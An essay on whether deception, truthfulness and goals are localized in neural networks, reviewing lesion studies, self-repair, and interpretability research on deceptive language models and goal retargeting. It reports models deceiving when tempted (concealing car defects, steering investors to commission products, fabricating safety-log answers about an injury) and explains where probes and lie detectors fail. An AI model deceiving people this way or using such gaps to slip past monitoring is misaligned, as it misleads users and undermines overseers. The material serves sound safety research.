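An adult male zebra finch sings a courtship song made up of a few syllables in a fixed order. In the songbird experiments that Hu and colleagues cite, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015, *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*) studied Nif, a brain region that sends signals to HVC, which controls the song's timing. They injected Nif with a drug that silences neurons. The five birds still sang, usually within 20 minutes, but they made the variable, shapeless sounds of a young bird just starting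 to learn. This suggested that Nif was essential to normal song, but when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later with songs that were close to normal.

The birds had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song through practice. The rest of the brain must already have had what it needed to produce the song. To find out why silencing had such a large effect, the researchers recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. HVC's activity dropped sharply and its pattern during singing changed, but both returned to normal within days. Nif had apparently supplied background excitation, and HVC's neurons adjusted to its loss.

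The same thing happened in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined their performance. The researchers later destroyed this area in one of the rats, and ten days after the operation the rat performed as well as before. Otchy and colleagues call a region "permissive" if a behaviour depends on its activity but not on any information it supplies, and "instructive" if it supplies essential information that is not available elsewhere. Suddenly silencing a region does not show which kind it is.

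A language model's weights do not change while it runs, so it cannot slowly adjust to a missing component as HVC does. Ablating a component is therefore more like silencing Nif than destroying it, and a large drop in performance can mislead in the same way.

A small loss can be just as misleading if another part can do the same job. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) describes the mouse experiments in which one hemisphere restored a planned movement in the other. The team also cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres and found that each could hold the plan by itself. Shaul Druckmann, one of the researchers, compared the arrangement, in comments to the US government's BRAIN Initiative, to two roller coasters running side by side and joined by a big rubber band, which eventually pulls one back if it comes off its track.

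*Methods matter*, a guide to lesion experiments, describes a similar case in which two regions can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that permanently loses one soon recovers, but an animal that loses both has lasting difficulty.

The apparent effect of a lesion also depends on the test. Fridriksson notes that some language models keep their scores on a widely used multiple-choice exam after losing 40% of their layers, although they get steadily worse at predicting ordinary text. Other lesions damage everything at once. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set to zero the 1% of weights that mattered most across several languages. They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters,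 it rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, which is worse than picking tokens at random. A model this damaged can neither lie nor tell the truth. Removing weights that mattered mainly for one language did more selective damage. An experiment on deception similarly needs a lesion that impairs lying without impairing honest answers.

### Self-repair in language models

When researchers remove part of a language model, the remaining parts often make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. An attention head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. Self-repair is then

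self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of each head in a 1-billion-parameter model with its output on unrelated text, and repeated this over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model predicted the token better without the head.

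Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than a backup component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplied 0.5, and removing the head increases the remaining contributions by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

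*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures what contributes to self-repair in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, after ten heads that retrieve answers from earlier text are removed. Self-repair restored 0.97 logits of the right answer's lead over the alternative, enough to multiply its odds by 2.6. The remaining heads and feed-forward blocks supplied 0.51 logits. The rest came from the division step and from heads that normally suppress whatever token the model is about to repeat, which suppressed the right answer less once the retrieval heads were removed.

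Backup components can be hard to find until the main ones are removed. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" with the correct name. Researchers have identified three main attention heads that supply the name and eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's other 141 heads by how much damage each caused when removed alone. This ranking separated the eight backups from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much more important they became after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

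That method works only if researchers already know the main heads. Otherwise, they would have to try combinations, and a model with 1,024 heads has about 524,000 pairs and 178 million sets of three. Removing one head at a time takes much less computation but can miss any function that has a backup.

### Repair that was there all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer an alternative to the explanation that self-repair occurs because other parts take over a function, which would suggest that the function is distributed. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for 52.7% to 56.6% of the preference for the correct verdict.

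Instead of just deleting this core, the researchers adjusted its signal in steps. At a setting of λ = 1 the signal had its normal value, at λ = 0 it was neutral between true and false, and at λ = −1 it had the value for the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of most of the later components they tested followed a straight line:

*E*(λ) = *a* + γλ

Here *a* is a constant and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Of the 81 components, 52 had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights because they push against the core.

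For example, suppose the core contributes 4λ to the correct verdict and a counterweight contributes 0.5 − 1.5λ, where λ is normally 1 and is 0 when the core's signal is neutral. The total is normally 4 − 1 = 3, and neutralizing the signal reduces it to 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The total falls by only 2.5, although the core's contribution falls by 4, because the counterweight no longer has a signal to oppose. Its change of 1.5 can look like repair, but it follows the same rule before and after the experiment.

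If this explanation holds generally, self-repair is weak evidence that a function is distributed, because a counterweight doesn't need to contain a spare copy of the judgement. But it may not. Rushing and Nanda, who studied ordinary text, doubted that self-repair had a single cause, and Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied one narrow task. Their linear fits predicted results at new settings within the tested range fairly well, but failed when they pushed the core's signal further.

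Strikingly few neurons carried much of the model's judgement about truth, which a model needs in order to lie knowingly. However, the researchers looked for this core among components that raise or lower the scores of words meaning "true" or "false", so the neurons they found may help the model choose the word for its verdict rather than work out whether the statement is true. Nearly half of the model's preference for the correct verdict also remained when they reversed the core's signal.

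### Five settings in which deception pays

The first attempts to locate lying by intervening on parts of a model used models that researchers had told to lie. In 2023, *Localizing Lying in Llama* reported that three methods pointed to the same five layers of Llama-2-70b-chat. Intervening on 46 attention heads, less than 1% of the total, made the lying model answer honestly across four versions of the prompt and six datasets. However, those heads may have carried the instruction to lie rather than anything the model would use to deceive without being told to.

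In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) created situations in which deception is useful, rather than directly instructing models to deceive. They studied four models that write out their reasoning before they act: three distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

| Setting | What only the model knows | What counts as deception |
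| --- | --- | --- |
| Card game | Its own cards | Claiming a rank that does not match the cards it plays face down |
| Maze guide | The whole maze and the shortest routes | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest route |
| Investment adviser | Expected returns, risks and its own commissions | Recommending the product that pays it most and is worst for the investor |
| Used-car sale | The car's defects | Concealing the defect the buyer asks about |
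| Job offer | Its other offers | Claiming a better offer that it does not have |

The label follows from the facts of each game, so nobody has to judge whether the model meant to deceive. But a careless mistake by the maze guide may count as deception. Some of the prompts also come close to requesting deception. They tell the maze guide to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and they make the car seller choose between an action called "disclose issue" and one called "conceal issue".

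### Finding the moment of commitment

To find out when a model commits itself to deceiving, Merrill and Srivastava cut off its reasoning after sentence *k* and had it continue from there many times. The estimated deception rate at that point is

*p̂*(*k*) = (1/*M*) × Σ 1[continuation *j* is deceptive]

where the sum runs over *M* continuations and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They used *M* = 50. If 12 of the 50 continuations are deceptive before a certain sentence and 31 after it, the rate has jumped from 0.24 to 0.62. The researchers counted a rise of more than 0.3 across one sentence as a moment of commitment. With 50 continuations, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 0.1, so chance alone would seldom produce such a rise.

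In one card game, the rate jumped at a sentence that began "Putting it all together", after the model had been weighing its options. People reading the reasoning generally noticed the change too. In a test with 100 excerpts, the share that most readers judged to be heading for deception rose from 26.1% to 78.7% when the excerpts included the sentence where the rate jumped.

The share of deceptive traces with such a moment ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the others, the deception rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start. A model that would deceive 80% of the time before it begins to reason cannot show a rise of 0.3 unless the rate falls first. This might explain why GPT-OSS-20B had a sharp turn towards honesty in 71.0% of its honest traces but seldom had one towards deception.

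The researchers also trained classifiers to recognize moments of commitment in four of the settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words had AUROCs of at most 0.544, little better than chance. The best classifiers that combined activations with attention patterns scored between 0.701 and 0.755. The useful attention signals came from early, middle and late layers, so it was easier to locate the moment of commitment in the text than in a particular part of the network.

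### Swapping attention heads

Merrill and Srivastava then tested whether particular heads help to produce the commitment:

1. They took the reasoning up to the jump, the deceptive sentence that came next, and an honest continuation that the same model had written from the same point.
2. They recorded every head's activations on both versions.
3. They estimated how much less likely the deceptive sentence would become if each head had its "honest" activations instead.
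4. They swapped the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and kept the smallest set that cut the sentence's likelihood at least in half on a group of card games.
5. They tested this fixed set on new card games and in the other settings.

The table shows the average reduction in the likelihood of the deceptive sentence. The "deceptive swap" is a control in which the same heads receive activations from unrelated deceptive sentences.

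| Model | Heads swapped | Honest swap, card game | Random heads, card game | Deceptive swap, card game | Honest swap, other settings | Deceptive swap, other settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 2.5% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 13.6% | 34.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 52.8% | 18.7% |
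| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 27.9% | 67.1% | 77.3% | 69.1% |

The selected heads matter more than random ones. A second set of random heads, drawn from the same layers as the selected ones, had about as little effect as the first. The selected heads' effect also appeared in settings not used to choose them, so they do more than handle the vocabulary of a card game.

In the card game, replacing one deceptive activation with another cut the sentence's likelihood by 32.5% to 67.1%. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that these heads specialize in deception, because the swap should make little difference if they carry only the choice between honesty and deception. Merrill and Srivastava point out that the measure tracks one exact sentence, so activations from a different sentence are bound to disrupt it.

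The difference between the honest and deceptive swaps is therefore a better guide than the honest swap alone. In the card game, it ranges from 8 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B to 25 for the smaller Qwen model. Even this difference may overstate the effect, because the honest activations came from a competing continuation of the same reasoning, while the deceptive ones were averages over ten sentences from other conversations. A fairer comparison would use a different deceptive sentence that the model had written from the same point.

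In another control, the researchers kept the original activations and added the average difference between deceptive and honest ones. This push towards deception should not make a deceptive sentence less likely. It had little effect on the three smaller models, reducing the likelihood by at most 10.8%. But on GPT-OSS-20B it reduced the likelihood by 50.6% in the other settings, which suggests that the selected heads in that model are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance.

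The percentages also apply to the average token, not the whole sentence. If each of 15 tokens becomes half as likely, the sentence becomes about 33,000 times less likely. But the model can still deceive using different words.

The researchers used the selected heads to steer the smaller Qwen model and see whether its behaviour would change. In each setting, they chose ten points from which the model was likely to deceive, and added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations while it wrote the next 50 tokens. The deception rate fell in every setting, but the average fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. Merrill and Srivastava regard this as a lower bound on the effect, because the model could return to a deceptive plan once the steering stopped. The result is consistent with a small group of heads making deception more likely, but it does not show that deception depends on them.

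### Removing deception and training it back in

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a small model with 82 million parameters, and concluded that it was distributed. He defined deception as giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for a false statement. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. He then repeated the following cycle ten times:

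1. Find the features most associated with 1,000 deceptive statements compared with 1,000 truthful ones.
2. Delete up to 50 of them, stopping before the model's general language ability suffers too much.
3. Retrain the model on the deceptive statements alone.
4. Measure the result and start again.

The deception score fell sharply after each deletion but recovered after each retraining, often to a higher level than before, and showed no lasting decline over the ten cycles. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko inferred that deception was redundant, distributed and entangled with the model's other abilities.

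The recovery doesn't support this conclusion, because the retraining taught the model the behaviour he had removed. Suppose all of a model's false answers depended on one neuron, and a researcher deleted it. Training on 1,000 false statements could then build the same ability out of other neurons, even though the original mechanism was perfectly localized. Relearning therefore doesn't show that the rest of the network already had the ability.

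The rise in perplexity does not show entanglement either. It happened mainly during retraining, and a model trained on a narrow set of text often gets worse at everything else. Kapelko acknowledges that he did not delete random features as a control. If perplexity rose just as much after random deletions, the damage would have nothing to do with deception. Putting a model through the same retraining without deletions would show how much of the damage came from the retraining. Researchers who edit a model's weights need a similar control, an edit at a random location.

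He may also have deleted the wrong features. His score divides a feature's highest activation on deceptive statements by its average activation on truthful ones, which favours features that fire rarely but strongly. A feature that reaches 10 on one token in a hundred, equally often in both sets, and is otherwise inactive scores 10 / 0.1 = 100. A feature that is steadily at 5 on deceptive statements and 0.5 on truthful ones scores only 10, although it is a much better sign of deception. The score also measures feature activity, not how often the model gives false answers.

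Otchy and colleagues avoided the problem of relearning by studying skills that their animals could not practise between the lesion and the test. The equivalent for a language model would be to delete the suspected mechanism and then retrain on text that contains no deception. If the model began to deceive again anyway, the remaining parts would probably have held some of the ability from the start.

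## What steering and editing show about location

Instead of removing part of a model, researchers can steer it or rewrite some of its weights. If a change in one place makes a lying model honest, the lying was not necessarily located there. Similarly, a passenger can stop a train by pulling the emergency cord in any carriage, even if the driver is in another. Fritsch and Hitzig's stimulation of dogs' brains also invited an inference from the effect of an intervention to the location of a function.

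Inferring location from steering or editing results conflates three meanings of "localized". It can mean that a probe can read the information from a few components, that changing the activity of a few components changes the model's behaviour, or that rewriting a few weights is enough to change that behaviour. Researchers have rarely, if ever, measured all three for the same piece of knowledge in the same model.

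### Editing facts

The best-studied comparison concerns facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where models store them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the sentence and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
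2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy version again, but restore the saved activations at one token in a few adjacent layers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

(*p*<sub>restored</sub> − *p*<sub>noisy</sub>) / (*p*<sub>original</sub> − *p*<sub>noisy</sub>)

For example, if restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.6, the effect would be 0.599 / 0.922, or 0.65. On average, the effect was largest in the feed-forward blocks of the early-to-middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that rewrites one weight matrix in such a block to replace a fact with a false one. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those blocks.

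Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where edits succeed, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit. The editing method ROME still achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, its usual target, and over 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

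Those two percentages make tracing look worse than it is. ROME worked almost perfectly everywhere but the last layer, so most of the variation probably came from that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when the researchers tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from the noisy sentence, as in the tracing experiment.

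Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because swapping a model's layers usually badly damages it. They accept that causal tracing shows where information about a fact is while the model processes a sentence, but where a new fact can be written is a different question. Their experiments covered only short factual sentences and fairly small models, so the result may not hold for more complicated knowledge.

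### The best possible edit at a random location

An edit can fail because it is in the wrong place or because it is a poor edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, separated these causes by searching for the best edit at each location. They started from an existing method for making a 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7B, more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and picks the 16 heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then shifts each selected head's activations along the difference between their averages on true and false answers.

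With this method, the chosen heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads, many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This suggests that truthfulness is localized in the chosen heads, but the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and calculate the directions, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor direction.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits directly. They took pairs of true and false answers to the same question and adjusted each edit to make the true answer more likely relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit changes the residual stream *r* to

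*r* + (*a*·*o*) *Wb*

where *o* lists the outputs of the layer's 32 heads and *W* contains the weights that normally write those outputs into the residual stream. Training chooses *a*, which sets how strongly the edit acts on a given token, and *b*, which sets what it adds. Setting *b* to zero for all but the chosen heads limits where the edit can write.

The best edits at the 16 chosen heads made the model about as truthful and informative as the same training applied throughout the model, but so did the best edits at many of the random sets of heads. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the model-wide training, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

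Some locations worked better than others, and 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. The edits were also not fully local, because only *b* was restricted. An edit that wrote through one head could still use *a* to read all 32 heads in its layer. The result shows that a successful edit, even a very small one, is poor evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made. It does not show that truthfulness was distributed to begin with, because training can build a new route to truthful answers.

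The same objection applies less to experiments that swap activations between attention heads, because the swapped activations come from the model itself and the experiments involve no training. Wang and Veitch also found that the heads with the best probes had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probability the model assigns to fixed answers rather than the text it writes. Those heads may therefore have some connection to the model's knowledge. But a developer could not monitor truthfulness by watching only those heads, because changes elsewhere can alter the model's output.

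### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Even at a single layer, the direction that best detects a property may not be the best one for changing it. In the earlier two-neuron example, the best probe subtracted neuron 2, which held only noise, from neuron 1, which held the signal plus the same noise. But lies and honest statements differ on average only in neuron 1, so raising neuron 1 alone turns an honest state into a lying one. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower neuron 2, which could disrupt any later component that uses it.

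Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions given by

(Σ + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup> Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for that variation, as the two-neuron probe does, while a very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. The researchers adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the plain difference than probing did, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. The result concerns directions calculated from this formula, and probes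 trained in the usual way may behave differently.

The gap between detection and control can be much wider. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly distinguished the two kinds of question. But steering along the difference between the average activations made the model invent answers more often. Steering along another direction that detected invented places reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. That direction was nearly perpendicular, at about 83 degrees, to one that made the model decline to answer. Recognizing that a place does not exist and declining to answer are evidently different steps, since the model can do the first without the second.

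By contrast, one direction both detected and controlled the format of the model's output. When asked for data in JSON format, the model always wrapped it in extra formatting marks. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 removed these marks every time, and none of 100 random directions did so. Researchers have also linked refusal to a low-dimensional signal, so some behaviours seem to have a compact control. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detecting and controlling directions did not predict which behaviours could be steered, so researchers have to test each one.

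### Lying on instruction and under temptation

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, ran such a test for deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit relevant facts. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and Luikham calls deception in response to these spontaneous. In one such prompt, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a press injured a worker after its guard failed. Reporting this would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines, and the user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Another language model judged whether the answers to prompts of this kind were deceptive. In a sample of 120, it agreed with a human rater on 85% of the fabrication ratings and 82% of the omission ratings.

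Luikham then compared the directions that separate deceptive from honest activations in instructed and spontaneous deception. Over the tokens of the response, at layer 35 of 80, the two directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, whereas two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.011. Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore share a component, but their directions are still about 60 degrees apart. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, the cosines were only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

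Probes also worked well on the response but poorly at the end of the prompt:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

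The last probe barely beat chance, and it did little better at the other layers tested, from 20 to 40. Nevertheless, the last prompt token yielded the best directions for steering. Luikham applied them to every token at layers 19 to 32, and the judge scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 100 (deceptive):

| Prompt | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
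| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempted to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Tempted to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Told to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Adding the directions had the opposite effect. On the prompts that tempted the model to fabricate, the instructed direction raised the average score from 6.2 to 84.8, and the spontaneous one raised it to 45.9. Adding random directions left the score between 3.9 and 7.3.

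The model seldom fabricated spontaneously, so Luikham looked separately at the cases in which it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.55% of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86.2% honest, compared with an average of 35% for six random directions. The first two percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 cases, a sample small enough that the difference between them could be chance, but both directions clearly did better than the random ones.

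The random directions were a somewhat weak control because they disrupted the model less. Perplexity on ordinary text was 4.81 without steering, at most 5.21 after subtracting a random direction, and 7.28 or 8.11 after subtracting one of the two fabrication directions. Some of the extra honest answers could therefore have come from general disruption. Disruption alone would not explain why adding the fabrication directions produced so much more fabrication.

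A direction can steer a model well even when a probe that uses it classifies prompts poorly. An AUROC of 0.604 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.37 standard deviations between the two groups, which is too small to classify single prompts reliably. Steering can still work because researchers can estimate the direction by averaging over many prompts, then push the model's activations along it much further than they normally vary, at every token and in 14 layers.

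The instructed direction may also represent the instruction rather than the deception. Subtracting it could work like telling the model to be honest, which might stop a spontaneous lie even if that lie never involved the same signal. The instructed and spontaneous directions were nearly at right angles at the last prompt token, at least at layer 35, yet steering with either one reduced deception in both settings. A direction that suppresses lying may therefore not be the only one that does.

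Luikham studied only one model. Another language model wrote the scenarios, so it is unclear how realistic they are. Luikham had also planned to study misleading truths, but the model being studied did not spontaneously produce enough of them.

### A truth signal that the answers barely depend on

Conversely, a signal can be easy to read but have little effect on behaviour. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar from 1500. With this persona, the models labelled 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 as true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probe readings shifted in the same direction.

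Deleting the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the model's answers by only 0% to 13%. It should have removed most of the effect if the persona worked by changing what the model represented as true. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Most of the persona's influence must have come through other parts of the model's computation.

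Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the model may still represent truth in a non-linear way that survives the deletion. Ghosh is also less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. Even so, the result is a problem for lie detectors that compare a model's statements with a truth probe. When the model plays a character with false beliefs, the probe's output may match the character's statements, leaving no mismatch to detect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas. A direction taken from the default assistant may therefore work less well for reading or steering when the model plays someone else.

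### What steering does establish

If steering along a direction changes a behaviour much more than steering along random directions that disturb the model equally, then later parts of the model respond to that direction in a way that produces the behaviour. This is causal evidence, and it may be enough for a developer to control the model. But it does not show that the lies the model tells without steering depend on the same direction.

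To show that, researchers would need to stay within the range of activity the model produces by itself. Natural variation along the direction should predict when the model lies, and removing that variation should stop the lies. Researchers should also check that equally well-designed interventions elsewhere work less well.

Steering results also depend on the test cases, because some answers are easier to change than others. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions they had answered wrongly. This response became 18 to 44 percentage points more common when a model's wrong answers to the same question varied, but only 2 to 5 points more common when it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Deception may work similarly. In Luikham's experiment, even random directions made about a third of the spontaneous fabrications honest, so some of those lies may have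 been easy to change. A steering method that works on such lies could still fail on a model that deceives more consistently.

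## Whether goals and traits have a location

A single goal can give a model a reason to lie in many situations, and a monitor has to catch each new lie, including kinds nobody has seen before. If developers could change the goal, the model would no longer have a reason to tell those lies. Some safety plans therefore target goals. These plans depend more on localization than lie detectors do, because developers can't rewrite a goal without knowing what to change in the model.

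### Retargeting the search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the most direct plan of this kind in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He called it "Just Retarget the Search". A search, in this sense, is a process that looks for a plan that meets a target. A satellite navigation system works this way. It stores the destination in one place, and changing that entry redirects all of its route-finding. Wentworth's plan has three steps:

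1. Find the model's internal concept of what developers want it to aim for, such as "what the user intends".
2. Find the model's search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it uses this concept as its target.

Wentworth assumes that the network has learned a suitable concept and has developed a general-purpose search that can work towards many targets. The plan also works only if the search controls the behaviour that matters. If some of the model's actions come from habits instead of search, changing the target will not affect those actions.

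Even if everything else works, developers still have to choose the right target. Wentworth did not think the plan was robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that a model may have a concept of what people care about, but that the concept may be too fuzzy to use as a target.

The main dispute, in the comments on Wentworth's post, is whether a search can be separated from its goal. No system can consider every possible plan, so it needs shortcuts that suggest promising ones. One critic argued that training would tailor these shortcuts to the goal. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose methods for judging which moves lead to a win would be little help if its goal were to maximize its number of pawns instead.

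Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. He also said that a search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and that developers would need to retarget only the outermost search. As evidence that such a search can exist, he cited a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he conceded that most people rarely use this ability and mostly rely on answers they already have.

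### Many values and no single slot

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner also put forward in 2022, gives a reason to doubt that there is a single target to rewrite. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making". Suppose someone tells a joke and finds it rewarding when a friend smiles. The reward makes the thoughts that led to the joke more likely to recur in similar situations. Many such events build up a "friendship shard", which influences the person's decisions when friends are around and may have little effect at other times.

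LessWrong's *shard theory* page extends the idea to neural networks, where reinforcement strengthens the circuits that implement a shard. Sophisticated shards might bargain with one another. A developer who changed one shard would leave the others in place, and might not notice them until the model encountered a situation that activated them.

Shard theory allows each shard to be localized, so a model could have ten shards, each in its own small circuit. The theory may overstate how much values depend on context. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares it with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning and objects that it leaves out top-down influences. For example, a person might decide on reflection that honesty matters, then be honest in situations where nobody has ever rewarded them for it.

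### A maze network that pursued two things

Researchers have tested these ideas in small networks trained to play games. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the network competently pursues something its developers did not intend.

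Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended partly on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This fits shard theory, which Turner, the study's supervisor, had helped develop. But it would also fit a network with one fixed rule for weighing nearby cheese against the corner.

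The researchers then examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test these, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. In 40% of mazes, this changed the most likely move at the point where the routes diverged if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze. The figure was only 11% if the cheese was in the same place.

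They could often redirect the network by setting one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value. The network then tended to go to the corresponding part of the maze, although it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, this averaged 0.647 with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695.

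Moving the actual cheese redirected the network better than either edit, so the network must also have represented the cheese's location in ways the researchers did not find. They describe its goals as redundant and distributed, even though changing one activation was often enough to redirect it.

This is less than Wentworth's plan requires. The 11 channels seem to represent where the cheese is, not the goal of reaching it. Editing them is like convincing a hungry person that the restaurant is on another street, which changes where the person walks but not what they want. To show that the network has a slot for its goal, researchers would need to change that slot and get the network to seek something other than cheese.

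### Readable plans in Sokoban

The maze network might just react to the cheese without planning a route. Sokoban is harder to play without planning, because the player must push boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban well although nobody built a planning procedure into it. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

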